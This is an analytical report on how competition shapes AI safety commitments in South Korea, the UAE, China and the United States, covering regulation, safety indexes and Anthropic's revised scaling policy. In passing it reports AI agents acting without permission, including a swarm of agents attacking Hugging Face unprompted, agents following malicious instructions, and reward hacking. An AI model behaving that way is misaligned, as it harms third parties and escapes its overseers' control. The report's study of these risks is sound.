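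But the government can relieve this pressure more easily than a market could. It has already postponed the final from the end of 2026 to February. Companies can also decline to compete. NAVER and NC AI chose not to try for the fourth place, as did Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist. An industry insider quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) said that many saw "limited returns relative to the risks".

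Losing doesn't shut a company out of government business either. On 15 December, SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are due to launch free public AI services that can connect to government systems. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, claims that the project has reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). Nobody outside the project has confirmed the figure, but presenting 90% as a success suggests that he doesn't think the project has to match those services to succeed.

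### From competing to pooling

The government has since decided that adequate AI may not be sufficient. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, convinced officials and companies that the global competition had entered a new phase. Bae wrote in September that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without "could become far wider than it is today".

From March 2027, South Korea's government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a separate frontier project. Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and the rest would buy training data. Participating companies must match the state's investment. If they match it in full, the total would be about $7 billion, slightly less than Alibaba's capital expenditure in a single quarter. The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, so even this project isn't an attempt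 to come first.

Ryu said the contest's participants told the ministry that reaching the frontier would require pooling resources. One option is a single company involving several of the country's top developers. Pooling would give LG and SK Telecom less reason to race each other. It might also speed up the country's AI development, since the partners would have ten times as many GPUs as a finalist gets from the contest.

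The two finalists may join the frontier project or keep adapting their models for industry. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that adapting models for industry has much future, because he expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae disagrees and argues that many industries care more about cost, speed and security than about having the largest model. If the professor is right, a protected market will support merely competent models only until someone offers a better domestic one.

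### NAVER and G42

NAVER runs South Korea's best-known search portal and, like Baidu, could lose advertising revenue to chatbots. It faces more competition from American companies than Baidu does, because Koreans can use Google and ChatGPT. It has responded by adding AI to its search and shopping services.

NAVER says services like these increasingly combine internal and external models. It can therefore improve a product without having the best model, so falling behind does it less harm. NAVER also benefits from local demand. NAVER Cloud is working with Korea University on AI for command systems and the battlefield, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems* (2026).

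G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Its investors include Mubadala, one of the emirate's state funds, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. The United Arab Emirates' national security adviser chairs the group, so G42 has little need to outdo a local rival to win the government's business. In 2025 G42 and a local university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, an approach that South Korea's contest would have ruled out.

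G42 also makes money from other companies' progress. It is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use. Its position is like Huawei's, except that G42 needs American permission to import the chips. Releasing a model late would do G42 little harm, but it could lose the campus if the US government stopped trusting it. A convincing promise to keep AI secure therefore probably has commercial value for G42.

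### Two safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets risk thresholds and explains what it will do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one. Nine are American, and the others are NAVER, G42 and Canada's Cohere.

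NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) was unusually direct about extreme risks. It defined loss of control as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published in July 2026, focuses on the company's services instead.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Loss of control, and misuse such as making biochemical weapons | Harm to life, harm to economic value, and unjust discrimination |
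| Testing | Every three months for frontier models, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Before launch for high-impact services in sensitive fields, with further evaluation afterwards |
| Response to the highest risk | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating |

The 2026 framework omits loss of control, the quarterly tests and the rule against deployment. It adds an AI Safety Center, set up in March, and gives the board the final decision on safety matters.

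NAVER may not have dropped the older promises. The 2024 framework is still on its website and now names the AI Safety Center as its manager, which shows that someone has edited it since March. NAVER doesn't explain in either document whether the new framework replaces the old one. If it does, competition is only one possible reason. Another is that a company that mostly builds services has less use for a frontier test than one that expects to train frontier models. But NAVER is also introducing agents that act on users' behalf, and a service review could miss a dangerous ability in the underlying model.

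There is some evidence that NAVER applied the 2024 framework. The company says it uses three Korean datasets on its HyperCLOVA X models, including ones that measure social bias. The datasets don't test for loss of control. Neither document gives the result of a quarterly evaluation or names a product that NAVER held back.

G42's February 2025 *Frontier AI Safety Framework* is closer to the American ones. METR and SaferAI, another organisation that works on AI risk, helped with it. It sets thresholds for help with biological weapons and for automated cyberattacks, and G42 may later add autonomous operation and manipulation. As risk rises, G42 is supposed to move up through four levels of safeguards for users and four levels of security against theft. Only the lowest security level mentions open-source release, so G42 would presumably keep the weights of a more dangerous model private. Mistral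 has made no comparable promise.

G42 gave itself a little over a year to put all this in place, in three phases, the last due to begin in February 2026. In a press release, G42 also promised yearly external reviews and a transparency report. Its public summary still describes the phases as a plan and gives no test results, so it doesn't show whether G42 has carried them out.

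## Chinese safety rules and company commitments

NAVER and G42 have each published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute graded three Chinese developers in 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and found that none of them had published one. Under a rule China introduced in 2023, all three must satisfy a regulator before they open a chatbot to the Chinese public. No American law required this at the time.

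### What a developer does before and after release

The main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public 16 days later.

The measures apply to services for the public in China. A company can train a model, use it in its own offices or offer it only to foreigners without going through them. To launch a public chatbot in China, a developer has to do roughly the following:

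1. Check the training data and drop sources that contain too much illegal or harmful material.
2. Test the model's answers and write up the results in a security assessment.
3. Submit the assessment to the regulator, whose officials can question the model themselves.
4. Wait for the regulator to register the service.
5. After launch, handle users' complaints, stop illegal output, adjust the model so that it doesn't produce the same thing again, and report the problem to the authorities.

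TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, published detailed tests in February 2024 covering 31 risks in five groups. The first group is largely political and includes separatism, extremism and inciting people to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None of the 31 risks concerns a model helping someone make a biological weapon or resisting human control.

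A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. It must also answer nearly all of a second set of questions, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. A 95% pass mark makes sense for offensive or politically sensitive answers, where the regulator mostly cares how often they appear, but much less sense for questions about weapons. If 1,000 people ask how to make a nerve agent and 50 get a correct answer, the model has refused 95% of them but may still have contributed to a disaster.

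At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, contacts told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that regulators still focus on keeping content within state rules (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). The labs follow those rules but find them burdensome, and they generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Kristy Loke, who wrote part of the report, adds that the State Council told regulators to act narrowly and avoid deterring honest innovation.

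The measures affect the race because every Chinese rival has to pass the same checks, so no company can gain time by skipping them. This resembles the minimum safety level in the extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, which let a leader be careful without losing its place. But the Chinese minimum covers sensitive answers far better than it covers weapons or loss of control, so two labs in a close contest can still save time by doing less testing for those dangers.

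The Chinese rules also leave a gap for open-weight models. In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the safety of the model itself as moderate, about level with an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gave a better rating only to the model combined with external risk controls that filter inputs and outputs. Someone in Frankfurt who downloads the weights gets the model without those controls, and the Chinese measures don't require them to add any.

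### Labels, ethics committees and AI companions

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have also required labels on AI-generated content. Text, pictures, audio and video generally need both a mark that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The labels help people recognise fakes and platforms trace them, but they don't limit what a model can do.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and monitoring AI risks more closely. It creates no new legal requirements for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and tests models.

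The ethics review measures are more demanding. China's industry ministry and nine other institutions issued them on 2 April 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. A draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministry removed that exception. A company can hire a service centre to review a project, but the same centre can't carry out both the initial review and the expert review.

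An ethics committee could in principle stop a dangerous project before a model exists. How often committees do this will depend on what they must look for, and two state-linked institutes have yet to write the supporting standards. A company's own committee may also hesitate to block a project that its managers think will beat a rival.

A fifth set of rules, on AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors and need parental consent for users under 14. They must also step in when a user seems to be in serious danger, for example of suicide.

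| Rule | Political content | Consumer harm | Severe risks such as weapons and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Main concern | Yes | Barely |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Partly, by exposing fake news | Main concern | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Possibly | Yes | Possibly, depending on the standards |
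| AI companion rules (2026) | Not the aim | Main concern | No |

The companion rules were an unusually clear test of whether regulation can override competition. Shortly before they took effect, Alibaba took the AI agent features of its Qwen chatbot offline while it worked out how to comply. ByteDance then did the same with Doubao, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). The two companies had spent heavily that year to win chatbot users from each other, yet both withdrew a feature users already had.

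The sacrifice was easier because both companies had to make it. Neither has made a comparable sacrifice to address a severe risk, but no binding rule has required one.

### Severe risks in official guidance

Chinese officials discuss weapons and loss of control, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it in September 2025 and September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that the second version pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and recommends a national system for assessing AI safety. It adds that the science of measuring such risks is still immature worldwide, including in China.

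According to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, the risks in the TC260 framework include AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction and AI that copies itself without permission. China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.

These documents show that officials know about severe risks, but they are weaker evidence of how much officials worry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape human control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described a regulator that was in no hurry to issue more binding rules and preferred to keep its influence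 through TC260's yearly updates.

Officials have become more explicit since then. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026, his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thinks it is still unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. In September, Concordia AI reported that the internet regulator had raised loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology.

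Standards are moving more slowly. TC260 set up a separate working group on AI safety in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and at the first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists TC260's six priorities for 2026. They concern more everyday problems, such as data protection, AI companions, and *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and none is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

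A 90-page TC260 report on agents concentrates on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also recommends limits on how much an agent can do alone and ways for people to interrupt it.

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain and the United States, though it isn't a government testing agency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) regards CnAISDA's launch in February 2025 as an important sign of how the Chinese debate was developing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University as its hub, which then had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

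CnAISDA's main work at that stage was representing China abroad. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that it also hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, in July 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. CnAISDA had no power to test a company's models or delay the release of a risky one.

### Four rounds of promises

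Chinese companies have made several voluntary commitments that go further than the law. The international model for them is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risks, publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

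| Commitment | Date | Signatories | Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | 16 companies, then 20. The Chinese ones are Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI | None of them signed |
| AI Industry Alliance safety commitments | December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, including Tencent | Alibaba and DeepSeek signed. Baidu and Huawei unconfirmed |
| Second round, under CnAISDA | July 2025 | Chinese developers | DeepSeek was absent. The others unconfirmed |
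| Agent safety commitments | February 2026 | 13 Chinese companies | Unconfirmed |

AI Frontiers names only three of the 17 companies that signed commitments in December 2024, and Concordia AI names none of the 13 that signed in February 2026. Baidu and Huawei may have signed either set of commitments or both.

The December 2024 text closely follows the Seoul one. The AI Industry Alliance, which released it, belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The companies therefore made these promises with official encouragement, which makes the promises weaker evidence of what each company would have chosen alone. The 2025 round repeated the commitments and added slightly more about frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek's absence from that round could mean that it no longer wanted to be bound, or that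 it saw little point in promising the same things twice.

As of a 2025 AI Frontiers article, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also uneven. METR's list of published frameworks includes no Chinese developers, so Baidu, Huawei and Z.ai are all absent.

Some companies have published smaller pieces of safety work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and with properly handling an incident in which an agent acted without permission. Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another for the company's wider security.

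DeepSeek's record is uneven. The *Nature* paper described safety tests of R1, but according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company seems to have released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without safety tests. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods against *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well by cheating at its task. Work like this makes a product more reliable, so a company has commercial reasons to do it. DeepSeek hasn't published a promise to hold back a dangerous model, which would have no such benefit.

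### How the AI Safety Index graded Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to reply.

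Seven outside experts gave the letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across all six areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
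| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |

The other three companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all scored above Z.ai. The institute didn't grade Baidu or Huawei. It chose companies mostly by their rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026 and by whether they were still investing in frontier models, so the omission of Baidu and Huawei isn't evidence of how careful they are.

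The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful. If five experts graded an area and one raised a company's grade from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01. The gap between Anthropic and Z.ai is far too large to explain this way.

A company's nationality does not predict its score well. xAI, an American company that has published a framework, scored below two Chinese companies that have not. Mistral, which is based in the region with the strictest AI law, scored lowest.

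Z.ai and Alibaba both got C- for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks and known incidents. That put them above Meta and just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But both got F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. Their grades were best in the area closest to what Chinese regulators demand. DeepSeek works under the same rules but got D- for current harms, so the rules don't guarantee a good result.

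The institute gave its experts a briefing on Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American habits. It says that the three companies' ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than their own leadership. The four companies without a safety framework got credit in that area mainly for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba also got a little credit for having safety teams.

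### Tests by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, which trains its own InternLM models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. Most Chinese companies have not published a comparable framework. It sets out how a developer should identify, measure and reduce severe risks, with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross.

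The two organisations also published tests of Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now more than a year old. The risks tested, which also included deception and AI that does its own research, were close to those that British and American evaluators study, and the lab used software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

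Concordia AI has since built a platform that tests models regularly. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it covers models from 15 developers around the world, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives each model separate risk indices for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In the early results, the indices rose sharply over a year in all four areas.

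In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The two findings are compatible, because such an index depends on a model's capabilities as well as its safeguards.

A model can be more dangerous than its predecessor even if its safeguards are better. As a rough example, suppose a model can do 20% of a set of dangerous tasks and refuses half of the harmful requests it gets. Multiplying 20 by 0.5, the share of requests it accepts, gives a risk score of 10. If its successor can do 80% of the tasks and refuses 70% of harmful requests, its score is 80 times 0.3, or 24, which is more than twice as high. A developer under race pressure improves capability as fast as it can, so its safeguards have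 to improve quickly just to keep the risk from rising.

Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*, in July. Concordia's database of Chinese technical research on AI safety holds more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, about 22 a month. Researchers at universities and Shanghai AI Lab wrote many of the recent papers, some with researchers from Tencent or ByteDance. China therefore has a good number of researchers who can study these risks, but few of the papers commit a company to anything.

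Tests of the models suggest that this knowledge hasn't fully reached the products. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The report is meant to show that Chinese AI threatens the United States, so it isn't a neutral guide to the whole field.

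### Why the commitments are thin

Race pressure may discourage companies from publishing risk thresholds, because a company that publishes one is promising to stop at a point where its rivals may carry on. Z.ai had only a short lead with GLM-5.2, so it has good reason not to make such a promise. American labs with similar worries have weakened their pledges to pause.

But race pressure doesn't seem to explain the differences among Chinese companies' commitments. Z.ai is under more financial pressure to release on time than Alibaba or DeepSeek, so if race pressure were the main cause, Z.ai should have the weakest commitments of the three. Instead, it scored about as well as Alibaba and nearly twice as well as DeepSeek, though three companies are too few to settle the question.

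Race pressure also does not explain why American labs under comparable pressure publish much more. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks while competing closely with each other and with Google.

A shortage of chips may make the pressure worse. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that labs without enough computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety, and that Washington would allow them more chips if it really cared about safety. These people would want more chips whatever the effect on safety, so their claims aren't disinterested evidence. A shortage also can't explain missing documents such as whistleblower policies, which take no chips to write.

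Reliance on regulators better explains why a company might not publish its own safety limits. Chinese labs treat safety as a matter of following rules, perform best on it where the rules are strictest, and took popular features offline when a rule required it. If the government sets the limits, a company may see little reason to add its own, and it could embarrass officials by announcing a danger they haven't addressed. The Future of Life Institute's report calls leaving everything to the government "complete passivity", at least as a plan for highly advanced AI.

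If labs do what regulators ask, as this explanation suggests, officials could require tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks fairly quickly. Race pressure would be less of an obstacle because the tests would apply to every domestic rival. American developers have published more commitments, but each can rewrite its own when a competitor gets ahead.

Small safety staffs partly explain why some companies have not written a safety framework. A start-up that is short of engineers may not have a team to run months of tests. But Huawei has a very large research budget and Alibaba has two safety teams, so neither can plausibly claim to lack the people to write a framework. G42 got outside help, and a start-up could too, for instance from Concordia AI.

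At ByteDance, a large staff with "safety" in its name may have little role in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The company reportedly created a department for AI data and safety in August 2026, with the same rank as Douyin. It grew out of a data team, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as finding, cleaning, generating and grading training data. Good data can make a model safer, but none of these tasks involves deciding whether to release it.

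Lagging behind the frontier is a weaker excuse for taking fewer safety precautions than it used to be. A lab that is six months behind can argue that American developers have already released models with the same abilities without disaster. But Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, appeared in April 2026. If Chinese models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, they would reach that level between August and November.

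Z.ai claimed to have done so at the early end of that range. In August it said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). A company's claim about a single test doesn't show that the models are equally capable. The excuse is also especially weak for open models. Anthropic can monitor how people use Mythos and block some users, but Z.ai can't do this with a model that people run on their own machines. The first open model with a dangerous ability adds a risk even if a closed model had it months earlier.

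Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted in July that China would become more cautious once its models were dangerous enough to threaten its own security, probably within six months. Some companies have since acted in ways consistent with this prediction. Concordia AI reports that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages by September and that Moonshot had limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks by late October. Neither step is a commitment about future models. But both came as Chinese models approached the frontier, while race pressure was as strong as ever, so the models' earlier distance from the frontier probably explains some of the companies' earlier inaction.

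The Chinese government has moved in the same direction. Reuters reported in July that it was considering limits on the release of advanced models, perhaps including open ones. By the end of October China had new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI argued that they would not end open-weight releases.

Chinese developers also face less public demand for safety promises. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, also discusses this optimism in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. American developers face a growing number of lawsuits from families who blame chatbots for a relative's death, which gives them a financial reason to document their precautions.

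The Chinese public responds to dangers it can see. When OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents operate a computer, became popular in early 2026, the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely. The guide's nickname, the "safe lobster farming manual", drew more than a million views on one social network. WeChat users forwarded a warning from the national cybersecurity emergency team more than 100,000 times. Government agencies later issued detailed advice, and the 13 companies had already signed their commitments on agents. People can't see in the same way whether a lab has tested its model for help with biological weapons, so a company gains little from disclosing such tests.

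### Safety work that Western scorecards miss

Defenders of Chinese developers can reasonably object to low scores, because a company that reports its tests to a regulator but not to the public will look careless in an index based mostly on public documents. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Z.ai may have scored higher than DeepSeek partly because it answered the survey.

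Paul Triolo, who wrote another part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, describes AI safety work in China as a network in which Shanghai AI Lab builds tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to govern them. He thinks foreign observers were wrong to look for a single safety institute. In an index that grades companies one by one, they get little credit for tests that other institutions carry out.

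Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish long prospectuses before they sold shares in Hong Kong, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* treats these as a new source on how the companies present their safety work. A company can face legal trouble for misleading investors, so its claims in a prospectus deserve somewhat more trust than those in a press release. However, the prospectuses describe risks to the company, which may not be the same as risks to everyone else.

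The state's testing has large gaps, however. CAICT's safety benchmark has included deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse since February 2026. But the categories it announced for the first half of that year included only some of these risks, and the results it published in 2025 covered only false answers and the security of coding models. Shanghai AI Lab has the technical skill to test for severe risks, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Baidu to hand over a model before release. The lab also develops its own models, so rivals may not want to share theirs.

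Direct tests of models partly get around the problem of unpublished work, because testers don't need a company's documents. The test results support the reply more for some companies than for others. In the index, Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms, where benchmark results count for a lot, than on any measure that depends on documents, so they may well do more than they publish. DeepSeek did poorly on both current harms and the document-based measures.

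CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It has usually published results without naming the companies, so a developer that spends an extra month on safeguards can't use a good result to win customers from one that didn't, and a developer with a bad result doesn't lose customers over it. If CAICT named the companies, a safe model would be worth more in the market, and testing would put a developer at less of a disadvantage in its race with the others.

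## How rivalry between the United States and China affects safety commitments

American developers have published far more safety commitments than Chinese developers, but some of their strongest commitments now depend on what competitors do. Politicians in Washington usually name China as the competitor that matters. The companies' own policies mostly refer to other developers in general, and their closest competitors are American.

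### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that promise on 24 February 2026.

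Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it falls behind, does less useful safety research, and leaves the least careful developers in the lead. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

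In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, the company says what it will do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
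| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March and expects a rival with weak safeguards to finish one in May. Anthropic has not promised to wait in this case, because it has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety in this kind of race. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this is weaker than a promise.

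The threshold is also high. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. The promises to delay may therefore not apply to any existing model.

However, the old pledge was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic even warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But to use that exception, Anthropic had to rewrite its policy in public and take the criticism, whereas the exception is now part of the policy.

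Anthropic's rivals had already made similar changes. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted them. Two months later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment.

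### Which rivals the companies name

Anthropic does not name China in its explanation of the February change or in its list of promises about competitors. It is much more direct about China in its requests to the government. In a statement on AI leadership in 2028, it calls for tighter controls on chips and distillation so that democracies can secure a "commanding lead". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has used the Chinese threat to argue against any slowdown.

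| Source | Words used | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" | Any frontier developer |
| Anthropic executive, quoted by Semafor | "if competitors are blazing ahead" | Any competitor |
| Anthropic's statement on 2028 | "a destabilizing neck-and-neck race with the CCP" | China |
| Donald Trump, quoted by Kumari | "whoever wins AI wins" | China |

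A Chinese lab could still count as a competitor under Anthropic's policy. If DeepSeek were about to build a highly capable model and couldn't show that it was safe, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would no longer apply. None of the three Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index has published a safety framework, and the lack of one could eventually free Anthropic from that promise.

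For now, if an American lab paused, another American lab would almost always overtake it before a Chinese one did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Anthropic stopped for four months, OpenAI or Google could overtake it, but the United States would still be ahead of China. Fear of China is therefore a poor argument against one American company pausing alone, though a much better one against all of them pausing together.

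Anthropic's recent conduct has been more cautious than its policy requires. In November 2026 it said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. No incident had forced the delay. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Investors evidently didn't panic. Anthropic's shares, which now trade publicly, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, though share prices can rise for many reasons.

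Anthropic will also voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary period is probably shorter partly because it could fall behind rivals that don't wait, though Anthropic also calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate.

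### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In September, Amodei had argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

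He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are much more informative, so an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make models safe and outsiders enough time to check them. Training would continue. His plan has three steps:

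1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Competition with China limits how much democracies can slow AI development. Amodei writes that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

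Suppose American labs lead by eight months and slow to three-quarters of their normal speed, while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The Americans lose three months of their lead each year, so it lasts 32 months. They make 24 months' worth of normal progress in that time, which gives them eight extra months for safety. At half speed, the lead lasts only 16 months but still provides eight extra months. The extra time can't exceed the lead, however much the labs slow down.

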